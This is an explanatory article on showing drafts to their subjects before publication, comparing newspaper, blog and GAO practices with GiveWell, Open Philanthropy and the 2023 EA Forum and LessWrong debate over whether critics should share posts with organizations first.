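# Sharing drafts with their subjects before publication in effective altruism and AI safety

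## What it means to show a draft to the people it describes

Pre-publication review by the subject means showing a text to the person or organization it describes before publication. Newspapers mostly refuse to do this, while government auditors do it routinely. It is also common in effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. In both, writers and their subjects tend to know each other, and writers often need their subjects' help again later.

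Much of the argument has involved GiveWell, Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy, the EA Forum and LessWrong. GiveWell is an American nonprofit that researches charities and recommends the few it thinks do the most good per dollar. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, became one of the largest funders of AI safety work, and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The EA Forum is a discussion site where people in effective altruism publish research, announcements and criticism of one another's organizations. LessWrong is an older community site about reasoning and AI, with many of the same readers. GiveWell and Open Philanthropy made review by interviewees and grantees a routine part of their work, and in 2023 users of the two sites argued over whether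 critics should show their drafts to the organizations they criticize.

### Four things a subject may receive

A writer who mentions having "run it by" an organization could mean any of at least four arrangements. With advance notice, the writer tells the subject that a text is coming, and when, and may or may not show it to them. With a right to comment, the subject sees the draft and may suggest changes, but the writer decides whether to make them. With a right to redact, the subject can remove specified kinds of information, such as trade secrets, but cannot stop publication. With a right to approve, the text, or some part of it, is published only if the subject agrees.

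Suppose that a writer has drafted this sentence about an invented charity:

> Lakeside Nets told donors that it delivered 50,000 bed nets last year, but its warehouse records show 31,000, at $2.40 each. Donors should not trust its figures.

The sentence contains a report of what the charity told donors, a count, a price and a judgment.

Advance notice alone does not let the charity change any of these. Suppose its director learns on Monday that a post about delivery figures will appear on Friday. She can look up the records, warn her staff and prepare a simultaneous response, a reply published together with the post. Less innocently, she can also send donors her own version first. If the writer adds a question ("your warehouse records show 31,000, so where are the rest?"), her answer may well lead the writer to change the count. But she still cannot object to the words "should not trust",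 because she does not know the post contains them.

If the subject has a right to comment, she reads the whole sentence, both the count and the judgment based on it. She might reply that 19,000 nets left from a second warehouse, whose records the writer never saw, and attach the receipts. If the receipts hold up, the count is wrong and the judgment has no basis, so an honest writer cuts both. Or she might have no receipts and ask only for a kinder ending, such as "donors may wish to ask how it counts deliveries". The writer can refuse, but giving her this right may still mean spending the next three weeks answering her emails, even if the text doesn't change.

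If the agreement gives the charity a right to redact supplier prices, the writer removes only "$2.40 each". But much depends on how the agreement words the category. If the writer had agreed to remove "confidential operational data", the warehouse count might have to go too. The draft would then say that Lakeside Nets told donors it delivered 50,000 nets and that donors should not trust its figures, but it would give no evidence for the accusation. Few careful writers would publish that, even though the charity had not redacted the judgment itself.

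A right to approve lets the director reject the sentence without giving a reason. More likely, she bargains, and the writer instead publishes "Lakeside Nets is working to improve its delivery records". Readers can't tell that this replaced another sentence. The right can also be limited to her own quotations, in which case she controls what she appears to have said and the writer still controls the count and the judgment.

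### Accuracy, goodwill and independence

Showing a draft for accuracy means having someone catch errors and supply missing facts. Goodwill means that the writer doesn't ambush people and that they keep talking to the writer. Independence means that the writer publishes what they believe. The receipts from the second warehouse serve all three, and there would be little to argue about if every exchange between writer and subject went that way.

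A charity's request for a kinder ending is harder to judge. Replacing "donors should not trust its figures" with "donors may wish to ask how it counts deliveries" helps goodwill, but whether it harms independence depends on why the writer agrees. The writer may decide, on rereading, that one discrepancy cannot support so broad a warning, in which case the new wording is closer to what they believe. But if they still think donors should not trust the figures, and soften the phrase because they will need the charity's cooperation next year, the text no longer reflects their view as well as it did. Neither version contains a factual error, so a fact-checker would pass either one, and readers almost never learn the reason for the change.

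Showing a source one draft may also harm the next article. A columnist in the trade magazine InPublishing warns that sharing an uncontroversial draft raises the question of what happens next time, when the article is more critical, and that this can lead to a sort of self-censorship. This seems plausible but is hard to measure, because there is no record of the sentences a writer decided not to draft. The same columnist complains about public relations departments that rewrite drafts in the corporate style, and about drafts that go to a committee and a senior manager for sign-off. These practices can make the style worse and take up time even when the subject doesn't dispute what the article says.

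### Reporters ask for comment and keep the text

Journalists have the most settled view on this, and Guardian News & Media's *Editorial code of practice and guidance* (2026) sets it out in two rules. Under the first, on the right to reply, journalists should make every effort to contact the subject of a story before publication, put the allegations to them and give them an opportunity to respond. The obligation grows with the seriousness of the criticism, and the time allowed should reflect the complexity of the issues. Under the second, nobody gets copy approval, and journalists must never offer it to secure an interview. They may let people see quotes to confirm accuracy, but may show someone the copy only in exceptional circumstances, with a senior editor's permission and no obligation to alter it.

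The subject of a Guardian article receives advance notice and the substance of the allegations. They have a right to comment on the draft only as an exception, and no right to approve it. Lakeside's director would hear that the records show 31,000 nets and could send her receipts, but she would not see the last seven words of the sentence.

Other large newsrooms follow about the same rule. In *What to expect when you're interviewed by AP*, an undated Associated Press guide, Kent tells interviewees that the agency cannot show them the story before publication, although its reporters may double-check facts or quotes on their own initiative. At the New York Times, deputy business editor Pui-Wing Tam wants reporters to contact even companies that they expect to ignore them. Tam's reasons, which Roush (2026) reproduces in *When NY Times tech reporters reach out for company comment*, are to avoid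 surprising anybody, to check facts, and to give subjects a fair chance to comment. These are roughly goodwill and accuracy, and Tam expects to achieve both without showing subjects the article.

Slover and Hoppe (2004), reporting for the Dallas Morning News, wrote that newspapers traditionally withhold drafts from their subjects to avoid even the appearance of undue outside influence on a story. Readers cannot inspect a writer's reasons for a change, such as a kinder ending, and withholding the draft keeps them from wondering whether the subject asked for it. Slover and Hoppe also noted that some journalists had already begun to let subjects read and comment on articles before publication.

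The rule can make reporting less accurate. A subject can correct only what the reporter thinks to ask about, and a reporter who asked Lakeside about the number of nets but not about their cost could print a wrong price in good faith. Checking individual passages with the subject prevents some of these errors. Poynter (2020), the website of an American journalism institute, reports that when the freelance reporter Tanya Mohn checks a quote, she tells the interviewee that she can't change or add anything unless something is factually incorrect. That condition allows corrections but rules out requests for a kinder tone. Newspapers have come closer to giving subjects a veto over quotes than over anything else. In 2012 the Washington Post tightened its rules after reports about its practices, and Poynter (2012) published the memo. Under the new rules, sources could see stories before publication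 only "extremely rarely", with the permission of the managing or executive editor, and a source unhappy with a quotation should preferably add to it, with an explanation to readers, rather than change it.

Publishers ask for comment to protect themselves as well as to be fair to the subject. In the United Kingdom, a publisher sued for defamation has to prove a defence, for instance that the statement was true or that publication was in the public interest. Guardian News & Media advises its journalists that inviting comment before publication can be an important part of the public interest defence.

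### Data Colada sends the draft a week ahead

Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joseph Simmons write Data Colada, a blog that examines other researchers' studies and sometimes presents evidence of fraud. Their rule is nearly the reverse of the newspapers'. Under their *Policy on Soliciting Feedback From Authors* (2019), they send any post that discusses someone else's work to that work's authors seven days before it goes live. They ask what they should change, and say they do not want to post anything "inaccurate, misleading, confusing, snarky, or poorly worded". They therefore invite requests about tone, which Mohn rules out, but do not promise to grant them. The authors have a right to comment, but not to redact or approve anything.

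The authors may also write a response, which the bloggers link to at the end of the post. If the response arrives within the seven days, the bloggers publish the link with the post. Otherwise, they add it when the response arrives.

Under this arrangement, a criticized author who spots a mistake in the draft could keep quiet until the post is published, then expose the mistake in the public response, where it would do the critics the most harm. To discourage this, the Data Colada bloggers may correct the post if a response reveals a problem they wish they had heard about earlier, leaving the response criticizing text that is no longer there. They say they hope this will motivate authors to raise such problems before publication.

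An earlier version of the policy, in force from October 2017 to November 2019, gave authors a small right of approval. The bloggers asked for a numbered list of objections, made the changes they agreed with, and mentioned the rejected objections in the post only if the authors allowed it. The current policy has no such step and leaves authors to publish their disagreement under their own names.

### GAO prints the agency's answer

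The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, gives the agencies it audits more than the newspapers or the blog give their subjects. Under its protocols (GAO 2019), an agency normally gets a letter before the work begins, stating the subject and main questions, and then an opening meeting. After collecting and analyzing data, the auditors hold an exit conference to confirm that the critical facts are current, correct and complete. They may discuss preliminary conclusions there, but they do not provide them in writing. The agency then receives the full draft, usually with 7 to 30 days to comment. This sequence lets the auditors settle much of the factual record before anyone argues about the wording of a judgment.

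An agency's formal written comments typically appear in an appendix to the report. If the agency disagrees with a finding, GAO notes the disagreement in the report and states its own position. If the comments do not arrive in time, GAO may issue the report without them and explain why they are missing. The agency therefore has a right to comment and is, in effect, guaranteed that its response will be published with the report, but it cannot block publication.

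Federal law requires a final GAO report to state any significant change to a finding, conclusion or recommendation that the auditors made because of an agency's comments, and to give the reasons for it. Neither the newspapers nor the blog has such a rule. If GAO had audited Lakeside Nets on these terms and then withdrawn its warning about the figures, readers would learn that the warning had been in the draft and why GAO removed it. Of the three practices, this one comes closest to remedying the problem of edits that readers can't see, but the remedy is partial. A softened adjective may not count as a significant change, and GAO does not reproduce the agency's technical comments.

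Agencies audited by GAO also hold something close to a right to redact. GAO asks the agency to mark any classified or sensitive material in the draft, rather than deciding for itself what qualifies, and keeps reports that contain such material off its public website. Marking a passage restricts who may read it but does not delete it, though for an ordinary reader the difference is slight.

GAO does not always show its drafts. It doesn't ask for comments when disclosure could endanger people or their confidentiality, when releasing the results early could compromise them, or when a report largely repeats earlier work. It gives no notice of its investigations into possible wrongdoing, because a warning might jeopardize them. When it fears a leak, it may have officials read the draft in front of its staff and return every copy. Data Colada's written policy makes no exceptions, even for a post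 alleging fraud.

GAO can risk printing a blunt disagreement with an agency partly because the agency cannot stop cooperating afterwards. GAO has a statutory right to agency records and can enforce it in court. A charity evaluator has no such power, so a charity that feels ambushed can stop answering its questions.

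## GiveWell and Open Philanthropy: review by interviewees and grantees

In its first years, GiveWell worked mainly from documents, such as grant applications and academic papers, and published as many of them as it could. As it became better known, more experts and charity staff agreed to talk, and much more of its evidence came from conversations. Readers can't check a phone call, so in 2009 GiveWell began routinely publishing conversation notes, which summarize what interviewees told its staff.

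### Interviewees approve the notes

According to GiveWell's blog post *Sharing notes from conversations*, staff at first often raised the idea of publication only after an informative call, though they always offered the other person a chance to edit. Some people agreed, but a couple were taken aback. They complained that they had spoken frankly because they did not know GiveWell would want to publish anything, and that they now felt "ambushed". They could still refuse, so the damage was mostly to their goodwill toward GiveWell.

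GiveWell then moved the request into the email that schedules the call. Good Ventures helped write the standard wording and used it too. In the email, GiveWell asks whether it may take notes for its website, and promises to send them to the interviewee before publication, keep anything confidential on request, make any changes the interviewee wants, and drop the notes if the interviewee prefers. It also asks permission to record the call for internal use.

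After the call, a staff member writes up the main points and cleans up the text before sending it to the interviewee. GiveWell tried sending full transcripts, but interviewees disliked having to read and edit so much. After the interviewee makes changes, GiveWell publishes only the approved version. But an audit in November 2012 found that it had published unapproved versions of two sets of notes. GiveWell apologized to both organizations, began storing private and publishable versions in separate folders, and started weekly checks.

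With the new email, nobody was taken aback any more, and the vast majority of conversations led to published notes. A right to approve probably does less harm here than in a critical article, because the notes report what the interviewee thinks, and the interviewee is the best authority on that. But the interviewee may strike out the remark that most influenced GiveWell, and then readers never see it, though the staff making the decision still remember it. GiveWell reported that its note-taker had become better at writing notes that people approve with few changes. Perhaps the notes had become more accurate, or perhaps the note-taker had learned what people would strike out and stopped including it.

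In October 2023 GiveWell decided to publish full notes less often. It says in *Notes from Research Conversations* that readers need the notes less because it now publishes many more pages explaining its grants and its assessments of programs. It still cites conversations on those pages.

### Grantees negotiate, and applicants may withdraw

A grant writeup contains the funder's judgment of somebody else's work, so the subject has more to object to. GiveWell had shown charities its reviews of them from the beginning. In July 2010, it resolved to do the same with anything a group might see as negative, because it had concluded that some of its blog posts sounded more confident and more negative than the evidence allowed. The group could propose corrections to "both facts and tone".

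Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell and later ran Open Philanthropy, which in 2014 had not yet separated from GiveWell. In *Challenges of Transparency*, posted on 11 September, Karnofsky (2014) explained why this review took so much effort. A funder that is open about its own results has to be open about its grantees' results too. If GiveWell admits that a recommendation turned out badly, its readers learn that the charity did badly. Good charities might avoid working with GiveWell if doing so exposed them to that risk.

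GiveWell therefore sent prospective grantees examples of what it had written about others, and often tried to agree on a first writeup before going ahead with a grant. Grantees could comment on later drafts, and the discussion and negotiation sometimes lasted weeks or months. They could also retract information that was not yet public. Organizations under consideration as top charities could often withdraw, in which case GiveWell would publish a page saying only that the organization had declined to participate. Some withdrew after reading a draft. GiveWell was "generally hesitant" to publish a writeup that made a grantee highly uncomfortable, and would rework the language to convey the important parts of its view while reducing the grantee's concerns as far as possible.

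Karnofsky said one benefit was accuracy, because GiveWell was often corrected on key points in these negotiations. He gave no example, but the claim is believable, since a charity knows its own budget and programs better than an outsider. Charities sometimes correct GiveWell even against their own interest. In 2018, the deworming program Deworm the World told GiveWell that a spreadsheet had counted one funding gap twice, which had raised the program's recommended grant by $100,000. GiveWell does not state whether the program saw the spreadsheet before publication.

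Charities need only a right to comment to make corrections of this kind. A charity that could not stop a writeup would have at least as much reason to send in evidence. The option to withdraw gives GiveWell access, because a charity may refuse to share its records unless it can back out later. That is a reasonable bargain, but the published reviews probably make the charities GiveWell has examined look better than they are, because those with the worst drafts have the strongest reason to withdraw. Readers can't correct for this, since a charity that declined at the first email gets the same one-sentence page as one that withdrew after reading a damning draft.

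In its public list of mistakes, GiveWell reports that it completed preliminary evaluations of a number of applicants between 2017 and 2019 but never published much of this work. In some cases it did not have permission to publish what people had told it. In others, staff had not found the time to write up the findings in a form they believed the organizations would allow. GiveWell calls this a substantial failure of transparency, but doubts that publishing the work would have changed any of its recommendations.

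Karnofsky wrote that when GiveWell's staff discuss their research with donors, they rely on having already agreed with grantees on "acceptable public formulations of our views and reasoning". A donor who calls for a more candid view may therefore hear the same wording that GiveWell negotiated with the grantee.

### Pew reviews the decision to stop funding it

In 2014 Good Ventures granted $3 million over two years to the Pew Charitable Trusts, a large American nonprofit, for a project that helps states reform sentencing and parole to reduce their prison populations. Open Philanthropy (2014) summarized the grant agreement, which was more formal than its earlier ones. GiveWell had to share every update on the project with Pew before posting it, and could publish one substantive update in each of two grant periods and one afterwards. GiveWell and Good Ventures needed Pew's approval to publish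 anything about legislation that Pew was still trying to get passed, because a funder's commentary might affect the negotiations.

Karnofsky (2014), in *Partnership with The Pew Charitable Trusts*, wrote that the parties limited the number of published updates because they expected review to be slow. Another clause allowed any party to end the agreement early, after which Pew would return the uncommitted money and the funders would make no further public comment on the project. In principle, Pew could have stopped its funders from commenting publicly by giving up the rest of the grant. The grant ran its full term, so the clause never took effect.

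Pew commented on both an outline and a draft of the 2014 writeup, and some of the results are visible in the published text. The writeup reports that, on average, prison populations in the states Pew had helped grew after reform, relative to states that had received no such help. It also quotes Pew's objection that its national research and publicity had reached the other states too, so the comparison counted part of Pew's success against it.

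The funders did not renew the grant when it expired in July 2016. Pew staff also reviewed Open Philanthropy's explanation, *May 2017 Update on Grant to Pew Charitable Trusts* (2017). By then a specialist, Chloe Cockburn, was leading the criminal justice work. She considered the national research, publications and meetings, which about half of the grant had paid for, less cost-effective than Pew's direct help to states. Open Philanthropy called this the biggest change in its view but did not know how to quantify it.

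In 2017 Open Philanthropy did estimate what the other half of its grant, $1.5 million, had added. That money had gone to work in five states where Pew would have been active anyway, and had increased the effect of the reforms there by perhaps 10 percent. This adds up to half of one state's reform, so a whole one cost $3 million. The 2014 estimate had divided total past spending of $25 million by the 27 states that passed reforms, which gives about $925,000 per state. The new figure was 3.24 times as high.

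The five states also held fewer prisoners, about 13,000 each on average, where the 2014 estimate had assumed 29,000. The same percentage cut therefore kept 2.23 times fewer people out of prison. In Pew's favor, the expected cut was larger, at 16 percent instead of 11, or 1.45 times as much. Together these changes reduce the estimated cost-effectiveness about fivefold:

3.24 × 2.23 / 1.45 ≈ 5

If each reform lasts ten years, as the 2014 estimate assumed, the cost of preventing one person-year in prison rises from about $29 to about $144. Open Philanthropy called these estimates extremely rough, which seems right because the 10 percent is a best guess that Pew and its funder reached together.

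Open Philanthropy wrote 3.64 instead of 3.24 in the footnote for this final calculation. The printed answer of 5 must come from the correct figure, because 3.64 would give 5.6. The error therefore did not affect the result, but it made the calculation look worse for Pew, and Pew's reviewers either missed it or did not get it fixed.

Open Philanthropy noted on the page that Pew's project disagreed with parts of the analysis. Pew objected that the calculation left out additional states where it and its partners had worked during the grant. If the money had also added 10 percent in five more states of the same kind, for example, the cost per state would halve and the estimate would fall by a factor of 2.5 instead of 5. But Open Philanthropy does not give the number of omitted states or its reason for omitting them, so readers can't judge the dispute. The page also quotes Pew's reply to the argument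 that the political landscape itself had to shift. Pew thought its coalitions with business, faith and conservative leaders had already helped to shift it.

Open Philanthropy told readers that Pew's staff had reviewed the page, but not what, if anything, the review changed. The page calls Pew effective and a worthy recipient of other donors' money, and attributes the decision largely to Open Philanthropy's own change of staff. All of this may have been in the first draft, or Pew may have asked for some of it or persuaded Open Philanthropy to remove a harsher sentence. GAO would have had to disclose a significant change made after such a review.

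### The Singularity Institute reads its own bad review

The same practice reached AI safety early. In 2012 many of GiveWell's readers wanted its opinion of the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit focused on the risk that a machine far more intelligent than humans could wipe out humanity. Karnofsky answered in a LessWrong post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, that GiveWell did not plan to recommend it. He thought that its arguments would make an AI catastrophe more likely if people accepted them, that it had several properties he associated with ineffective organizations, and that withholding money from it was probably better for its mission than donating.

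Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, had reviewed a draft, and Karnofsky included his comment in the opening paragraph. Muehlhauser generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially about the institute's past competence, or incorrect but not yet answered in clear argumentative writing. He said he was working on both problems. Karnofsky counted this significantly in the institute's favor, because an organization that admits its problems is more likely to fix them.

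The simultaneous response gave readers evidence that fact-checking would not have produced. That evidence was not impartial, since a director who hopes for a recommendation later has good reason to be gracious. But Muehlhauser also defended the institute, arguing at length in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* that it was a good place to donate. He wrote in the same reply that he enjoyed interacting with Karnofsky. By September 2012 Karnofsky had added a note to his post pointing readers to this reply and to one by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder.

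The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in 2013. In 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended a $500,000 grant to it, and MIRI staff also reviewed the page about that grant. The page shows few signs of having been softened. Open Philanthropy's technical advisors compared the work they had examined to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The page also describes MIRI's communication as often undiplomatic and mentions instances of unprofessional behavior by its staff. Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year because of its doubts about the research.

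Open Philanthropy reported MIRI's prediction that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, and that this would probably be true whether or not MIRI had made real progress. If MIRI was right, the reviewers' lukewarm verdict is weak evidence about the research. Open Philanthropy also linked to MIRI's later comments on the reviews.

The frank assessment didn't end the relationship either. MIRI (2016) announced the grant as its largest to date, and Open Philanthropy (2017) followed it with $3.75 million over three years. MIRI's case shows that a subject can review a very critical page without softening it, at least when the page accompanies a grant of half a million dollars. An organization that gets the same assessment without a grant has much less reason to put up with it.

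### Open Philanthropy writes less, and GiveWell keeps the review

Ten days after MIRI's announcement, Karnofsky wrote in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* (2016) that Open Philanthropy had stopped writing in detail about every grant. GiveWell exists to make recommendations to the public, so it has to show its reasoning almost completely. Open Philanthropy advises a few donors who can ask it questions directly, and its reasons had become harder to explain. Two blog posts on why AI risk deserved funding had taken more than 70 hours of Karnofsky's time and still gave only an outline. In politically contested areas, a detailed grant page could also help a grantee's opponents prepare.

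Grantee review was not among the main reasons for the change, although it had already kept some pages short. Open Philanthropy had earlier explained that it sometimes wrote very little about a grant, for example because the grantee was uncomfortable with what Open Philanthropy would want to share. It wanted to be able to do this without the short page "standing out as extremely unusual". Now that short pages are normal, a reader who finds a single paragraph about a large grant can't tell whether the staff were saving time or the grantee objected to a longer version.

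Grilo (2024), in *Should the main text of the write-ups of Open Philanthropy's large grants*, looked up the largest grant in each of Open Philanthropy's 30 focus areas. The grants averaged $14.2 million, and the main text of the write-up was one paragraph long for 23 of them.

Some grantees still reviewed drafts after 2016. MIRI staff, for example, reviewed the page on a grant of about $2.65 million that Open Philanthropy recommended in 2019. Review later became optional. Under a process that Open Philanthropy described in 2023 or later, the communications team drafted the page, and the staff member who investigated the grant approved it and could then send it to the grantee, who sometimes suggested corrections. Since Open Philanthropy was renamed Coefficient Giving, it has told institutional grantees that it does not typically run the text by them, but that they can ask to see a draft before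 publication. The text is now a paragraph of basic information, so it has less room for errors and for criticism that a grantee might want softened.

GiveWell expects to publish a page for every grant it recommends, and according to its *Our Approach to Transparency*, last updated in January 2024, all grantees can review and respond to the reasoning behind their grant. In November 2025, GiveWell reported that 22 grant pages were still unpublished three months after it had approved the grants. It had approved eight of those grants more than six months earlier. Review by grantees probably explains only part of the delay, because GiveWell says that writing its first drafts is one of the longest steps. It had already cut some review steps and made it easier for grantees to give their "review and signoff". It does not specify what happens when a grantee refuses to sign off.

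## The 2023 debate over showing criticism to organizations first

GiveWell and Open Philanthropy showed people drafts partly because they needed those people's records and goodwill. Someone who criticizes a charity on the EA Forum in their spare time may need neither. Jeff Kaufman (2023) argued in *Run Posts By Orgs* that such critics should usually show their drafts anyway. Kaufman, a longtime member of the effective altruism community, published the post on his blog on 28 March and shared it on the EA Forum and LessWrong.

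### A week's notice and no duty to edit

Kaufman proposed that critics send the organization a draft and wait about a week before publishing, unless the criticism is very urgent. He often tells an organization that he plans to publish on Tuesday and asks if it would like another day or two. If a key person is away, waiting longer is polite, but the critic can say no to an organization that keeps pushing the date back. The organization can use the time to write a response to post as soon as the criticism appears.

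The organization may also ask for changes. The critic can make them, or publish the draft unchanged and offer to discuss the objections in the public comments. The organization therefore has a right to comment, with the same seven days that Data Colada gives. But Data Colada asks authors what it should change, whereas Kaufman cared mainly about letting the organization publish its response at the same time as the criticism.

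Kaufman argued that an organization criticized without warning must either drop other work to answer at once, perhaps over a weekend, or answer late, after many readers have lowered their opinion of it. Most of those readers, he said, would never see the late answer. He granted that surprise helps a critic who wants to win a fight, but he thought people in effective altruism were trying to get closer to the truth together.

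After early comments, he added an exception for critics who fear retaliation, or who have had a bad experience with the organization and want no more contact with it. His example was Zoe Curzi's account of her experience with Leverage Research. He doubted that Curzi had given Leverage a chance to prepare a response, and he thought that was fine.

Kaufman also admitted that the community would lose a few good posts because of the practice. Being able to publish immediately strongly motivates some writers, including him. He wrote *Run Posts By Orgs* in one sitting, and knew from experience that he did not always finish a post if he had to wait a week to publish it. He therefore asked organizations not to make critics feel guilty about refusing changes, and typically not to push for more time.

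### A hurried answer and a prepared one

Kaufman was reacting to a 27 March post about Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving. A Forum user asked why its climate fund had granted $1.6 million to Qvist Consulting. After an hour or two of research, the user had found that Founders Pledge's published reasoning did not cover the grant and that the firm's website was an empty template. The user took no position on whether the grant was reasonable, but Kaufman thought the post read like an exposé of corruption.

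The researcher responsible for the grant was on leave that week but answered at length. The researcher said that the firm's founder was a leading expert on converting coal plants to cleaner sources of heat, and that the money would pay for studies in five countries over two years, at about $150,000 per country per year. Founders Pledge had analyzed the grant, the researcher added, but had not had time to prepare the analysis for publication. The user replied that the answer massively increased their confidence in the grant.

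Kaufman commented that the researcher had probably skipped steps in the rush, such as checking the answer with the grantee. The user countered that the grant was nine months old, and that following up with an organization was too much to require of someone who only had questions. The answer came quickly and satisfied the person who had asked, so the case is better evidence of a burden on staff than of lasting damage to readers' beliefs. It also shows how hard it is to decide which posts count as criticism, since one LessWrong commenter saw the same post as only a dull record of a search that had found nothing.

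Kaufman's good example was a post by James Snowden (2023), *Why I don’t agree with HLI’s estimate of household spillovers from therapy*. The Happier Lives Institute (HLI) compares charities by their effect on wellbeing. It had estimated that StrongMinds, which provides therapy for depressed women and adolescents, did about nine times as much good per dollar as giving people cash. Most of this estimated benefit went to people who received no therapy. HLI assumed that each patient lived with 4.85 other people on average and each of them gained 53 percent as much as the patient.

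The 53 percent came from three trials. Snowden, who worked at Open Philanthropy but was writing in a personal capacity, objected that two of them gave caregivers of sick children therapy adapted to the children's illnesses, then measured only one child per family. For the third, HLI had recorded a benefit to parents on one questionnaire that showed them doing worse than the comparison group. Snowden guessed that the true figure was between 5 and 25 percent.

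He sent HLI a draft, and published the post on 24 February at 18:18. Joel McGuire of HLI replied at 21:54 the same day, under a first heading that read "I blundered". HLI had indeed given the third trial the wrong sign, and correcting it lowered the 53 percent to 38. If the patient's own benefit counts as 1, the total benefit per household changes as follows:

before: 1 + 4.85 × 0.53 ≈ 3.57

after: 1 + 4.85 × 0.38 ≈ 2.84

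This is a fall of about 20 percent, which matches McGuire's revision of the full estimate from 9.5 times cash to 7.5. McGuire also called Snowden's other objections pretty reasonable, but was unsure how much further to lower the estimate. Using Snowden's range would have lowered it to 3 to 6 times cash.

HLI would presumably have found the same error if Snowden had published without warning. Because Snowden gave notice, readers on the first evening could see McGuire's admission and a table of other studies that McGuire had made while discussing the draft with Snowden. Snowden also left the point about the third trial in the post, so readers saw both the mistake and the correction.

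### The objections

Within about a day, the proposal had a score of 171 and 5 comments on the EA Forum, but a score of 19 and 69 comments on LessWrong. One Forum commenter guessed that Forum readers were tired of attempts to oust people on flimsy evidence, and that LessWrong had handled accusations better. Most of the detailed opposition did come from LessWrong.

Ben Pace, who works at Lightcone, the organization that runs LessWrong, wrote that nobody needed to check with Lightcone before criticizing it. Pace argued that readers can trust their picture of an organization only if they would have heard any bad news about it. Public criticism of MIRI, for example, had made Pace more confident about how bad things had been there, and that they had not been worse. Someone at MIRI took a similar view of criticism of MIRI, and wanted sending a draft to be optional.

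Pace worried most about critics who are afraid of the organization. They may also be afraid to say so, since that too could provoke retaliation. Pace imagined an employee of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX who had felt tricked by its managers before it collapsed in 2022. This employee would have had good reason not to contact the company first, and many people in that position would rather stay silent than do so. If showing drafts became the norm, readers could also treat a critic who had not done so as acting in bad faith.

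Kaufman answered that these critics should publish without giving notice, and he added the exception then. Pace said the exception helped a lot. But it helps a frightened critic only if readers don't ask why the organization received no draft, because an honest answer would reveal the fear. Kaufman wanted critics to mention that they had shared a draft and organizations to thank them for it, but he did not want users to downvote posts for skipping review. Once most critical posts mention sharing a draft, readers will notice when one doesn't. Kaufman also liked another user's suggestion that moderators pin a comment to posts whose subjects had no notice, which would make the lack of notice even more obvious.

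Another LessWrong commenter rejected the norm in every case, because it would inevitably keep some true criticism from the public. The commenter held that an honest, accurate critic owes the target no consideration, and that the organization's interests matter only to the extent that they affect the public. But Kaufman's argument does not depend on critics owing organizations anything, because readers are also worse off if they see an accusation and miss the answer. So even on the commenter's own principle, it matters how often review improves a post and how often it prevents one.

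One commenter objected that if readers form opinions from a post and never look for the reply, the community should work on that problem instead of asking critics to make allowances for it. Anyone about to give away $100,000 because of a blog post, the commenter argued, could go back and check for a rebuttal. The commenter also asked whether people should have to show positive posts to an organization's biggest critics. Kaufman thought this would be good in principle, but did not know how a writer would find those critics or whether they could be trusted with a draft.

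Kaufman replied that even careful readers end up misinformed if they see only the original post. He didn't remember where all his views of an organization came from, and checking hundreds of old posts before making an informal recommendation would take far too long. This seems right, and it means a late reply can fail to correct readers' views even if they aren't lazy or irrational.

On the EA Forum, Sarah Levin argued that critics should write to an organization before publishing only if it has shown that it will respond cooperatively. Levin would write to GiveWell first because it had answered earlier critics with serious technical discussion and large cash prizes. Levin would not do the same for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which had once failed to honor a critic's request for confidentiality while preparing its reply. Kaufman's exception covers critics who know this history,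 but newcomers don't know it. Levin added that Kaufman was in an unusually safe position, since he knew many of the movement's leading figures and was married to one of them, Julia Wise.

Another Forum user, Jason, supported the norm in most cases but saw little use for it when an organization had just made a statement or appeared in the news. He argued that its staff should already be expecting questions, and that a critic's reply to the statement eight days later would get much less attention.

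### When better posts make up for missing ones

A simple model can make the trade-off clearer. Suppose that a criticism is worth V to its readers without review, and that review adds g, after subtracting any harm from delay or softened wording. Suppose also that requiring review stops a share d of criticisms from appearing. For each criticism that somebody would otherwise have published, readers then get (1 − d)(V + g) instead of V. Review pays when:

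g/V > d/(1 − d)

If the requirement stops 5 percent of posts, review has to make the rest just over 5 percent more valuable to make up for the loss. Snowden's exchange with HLI probably added that much value. If the requirement stops 40 percent, the rest have to become 67 percent more valuable, which is a lot to expect from corrections and a prompt reply. Pace guessed that, for two earlier critics, having to contact the target would have raised the chance of publishing a year late or not at all by about 40 percent.

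The formula holds only if the lost posts are worth as much as the others on average, and by Pace's argument they may be worth far more. Of 100 criticisms, for example, 95 might be worth 1 each and 5 that expose serious misconduct might be worth 20 each, for a total of 195. If the requirement stops only those five, d is 5 percent, but the other 95 would have to more than double in value to make up for the loss.

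Kaufman's exceptions are meant to save those five posts. If the exceptions work, the posts lost will mainly be those of writers who lose interest during the wait, and there is no obvious reason to think those posts would be better than average. The proposal therefore depends heavily on whether frightened critics believe they can skip review without being penalized. Published posts can show what review added, but they provide little evidence about this because the critics who gave up did not publish anything.

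### Omega shows its drafts to Redwood and Conjecture

Three days after Kaufman's post, anonymous authors using the name Omega published a long critique of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on technical AI safety. One of the two main authors was a technical AI safety researcher, and the other had a non-technical background. Omega had shown Redwood a draft, and thanked it for its corrections. In the published version, Omega still called Redwood's research output underwhelming for the money spent on it. Omega also criticized Redwood's leaders for not treating work culture as a priority, and noted in brackets that Redwood had privately disagreed.

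After Redwood reviewed the draft, others still found much to correct. Jacob Steinhardt, an academic who had advised Redwood, commented that one failed project had suffered from poor execution rather than a bad choice of problem. Omega agreed and promised to make the distinction clearer. Some contributors also thought more highly of a senior Redwood researcher after reading Steinhardt's comment. On the day of publication, Omega rechecked a passage about behavior around Redwood's shared office with the person who had supplied it, and removed an incident that had not happened there. Redwood probably could not have corrected this, because it did not know who the source was or exactly what they had described.

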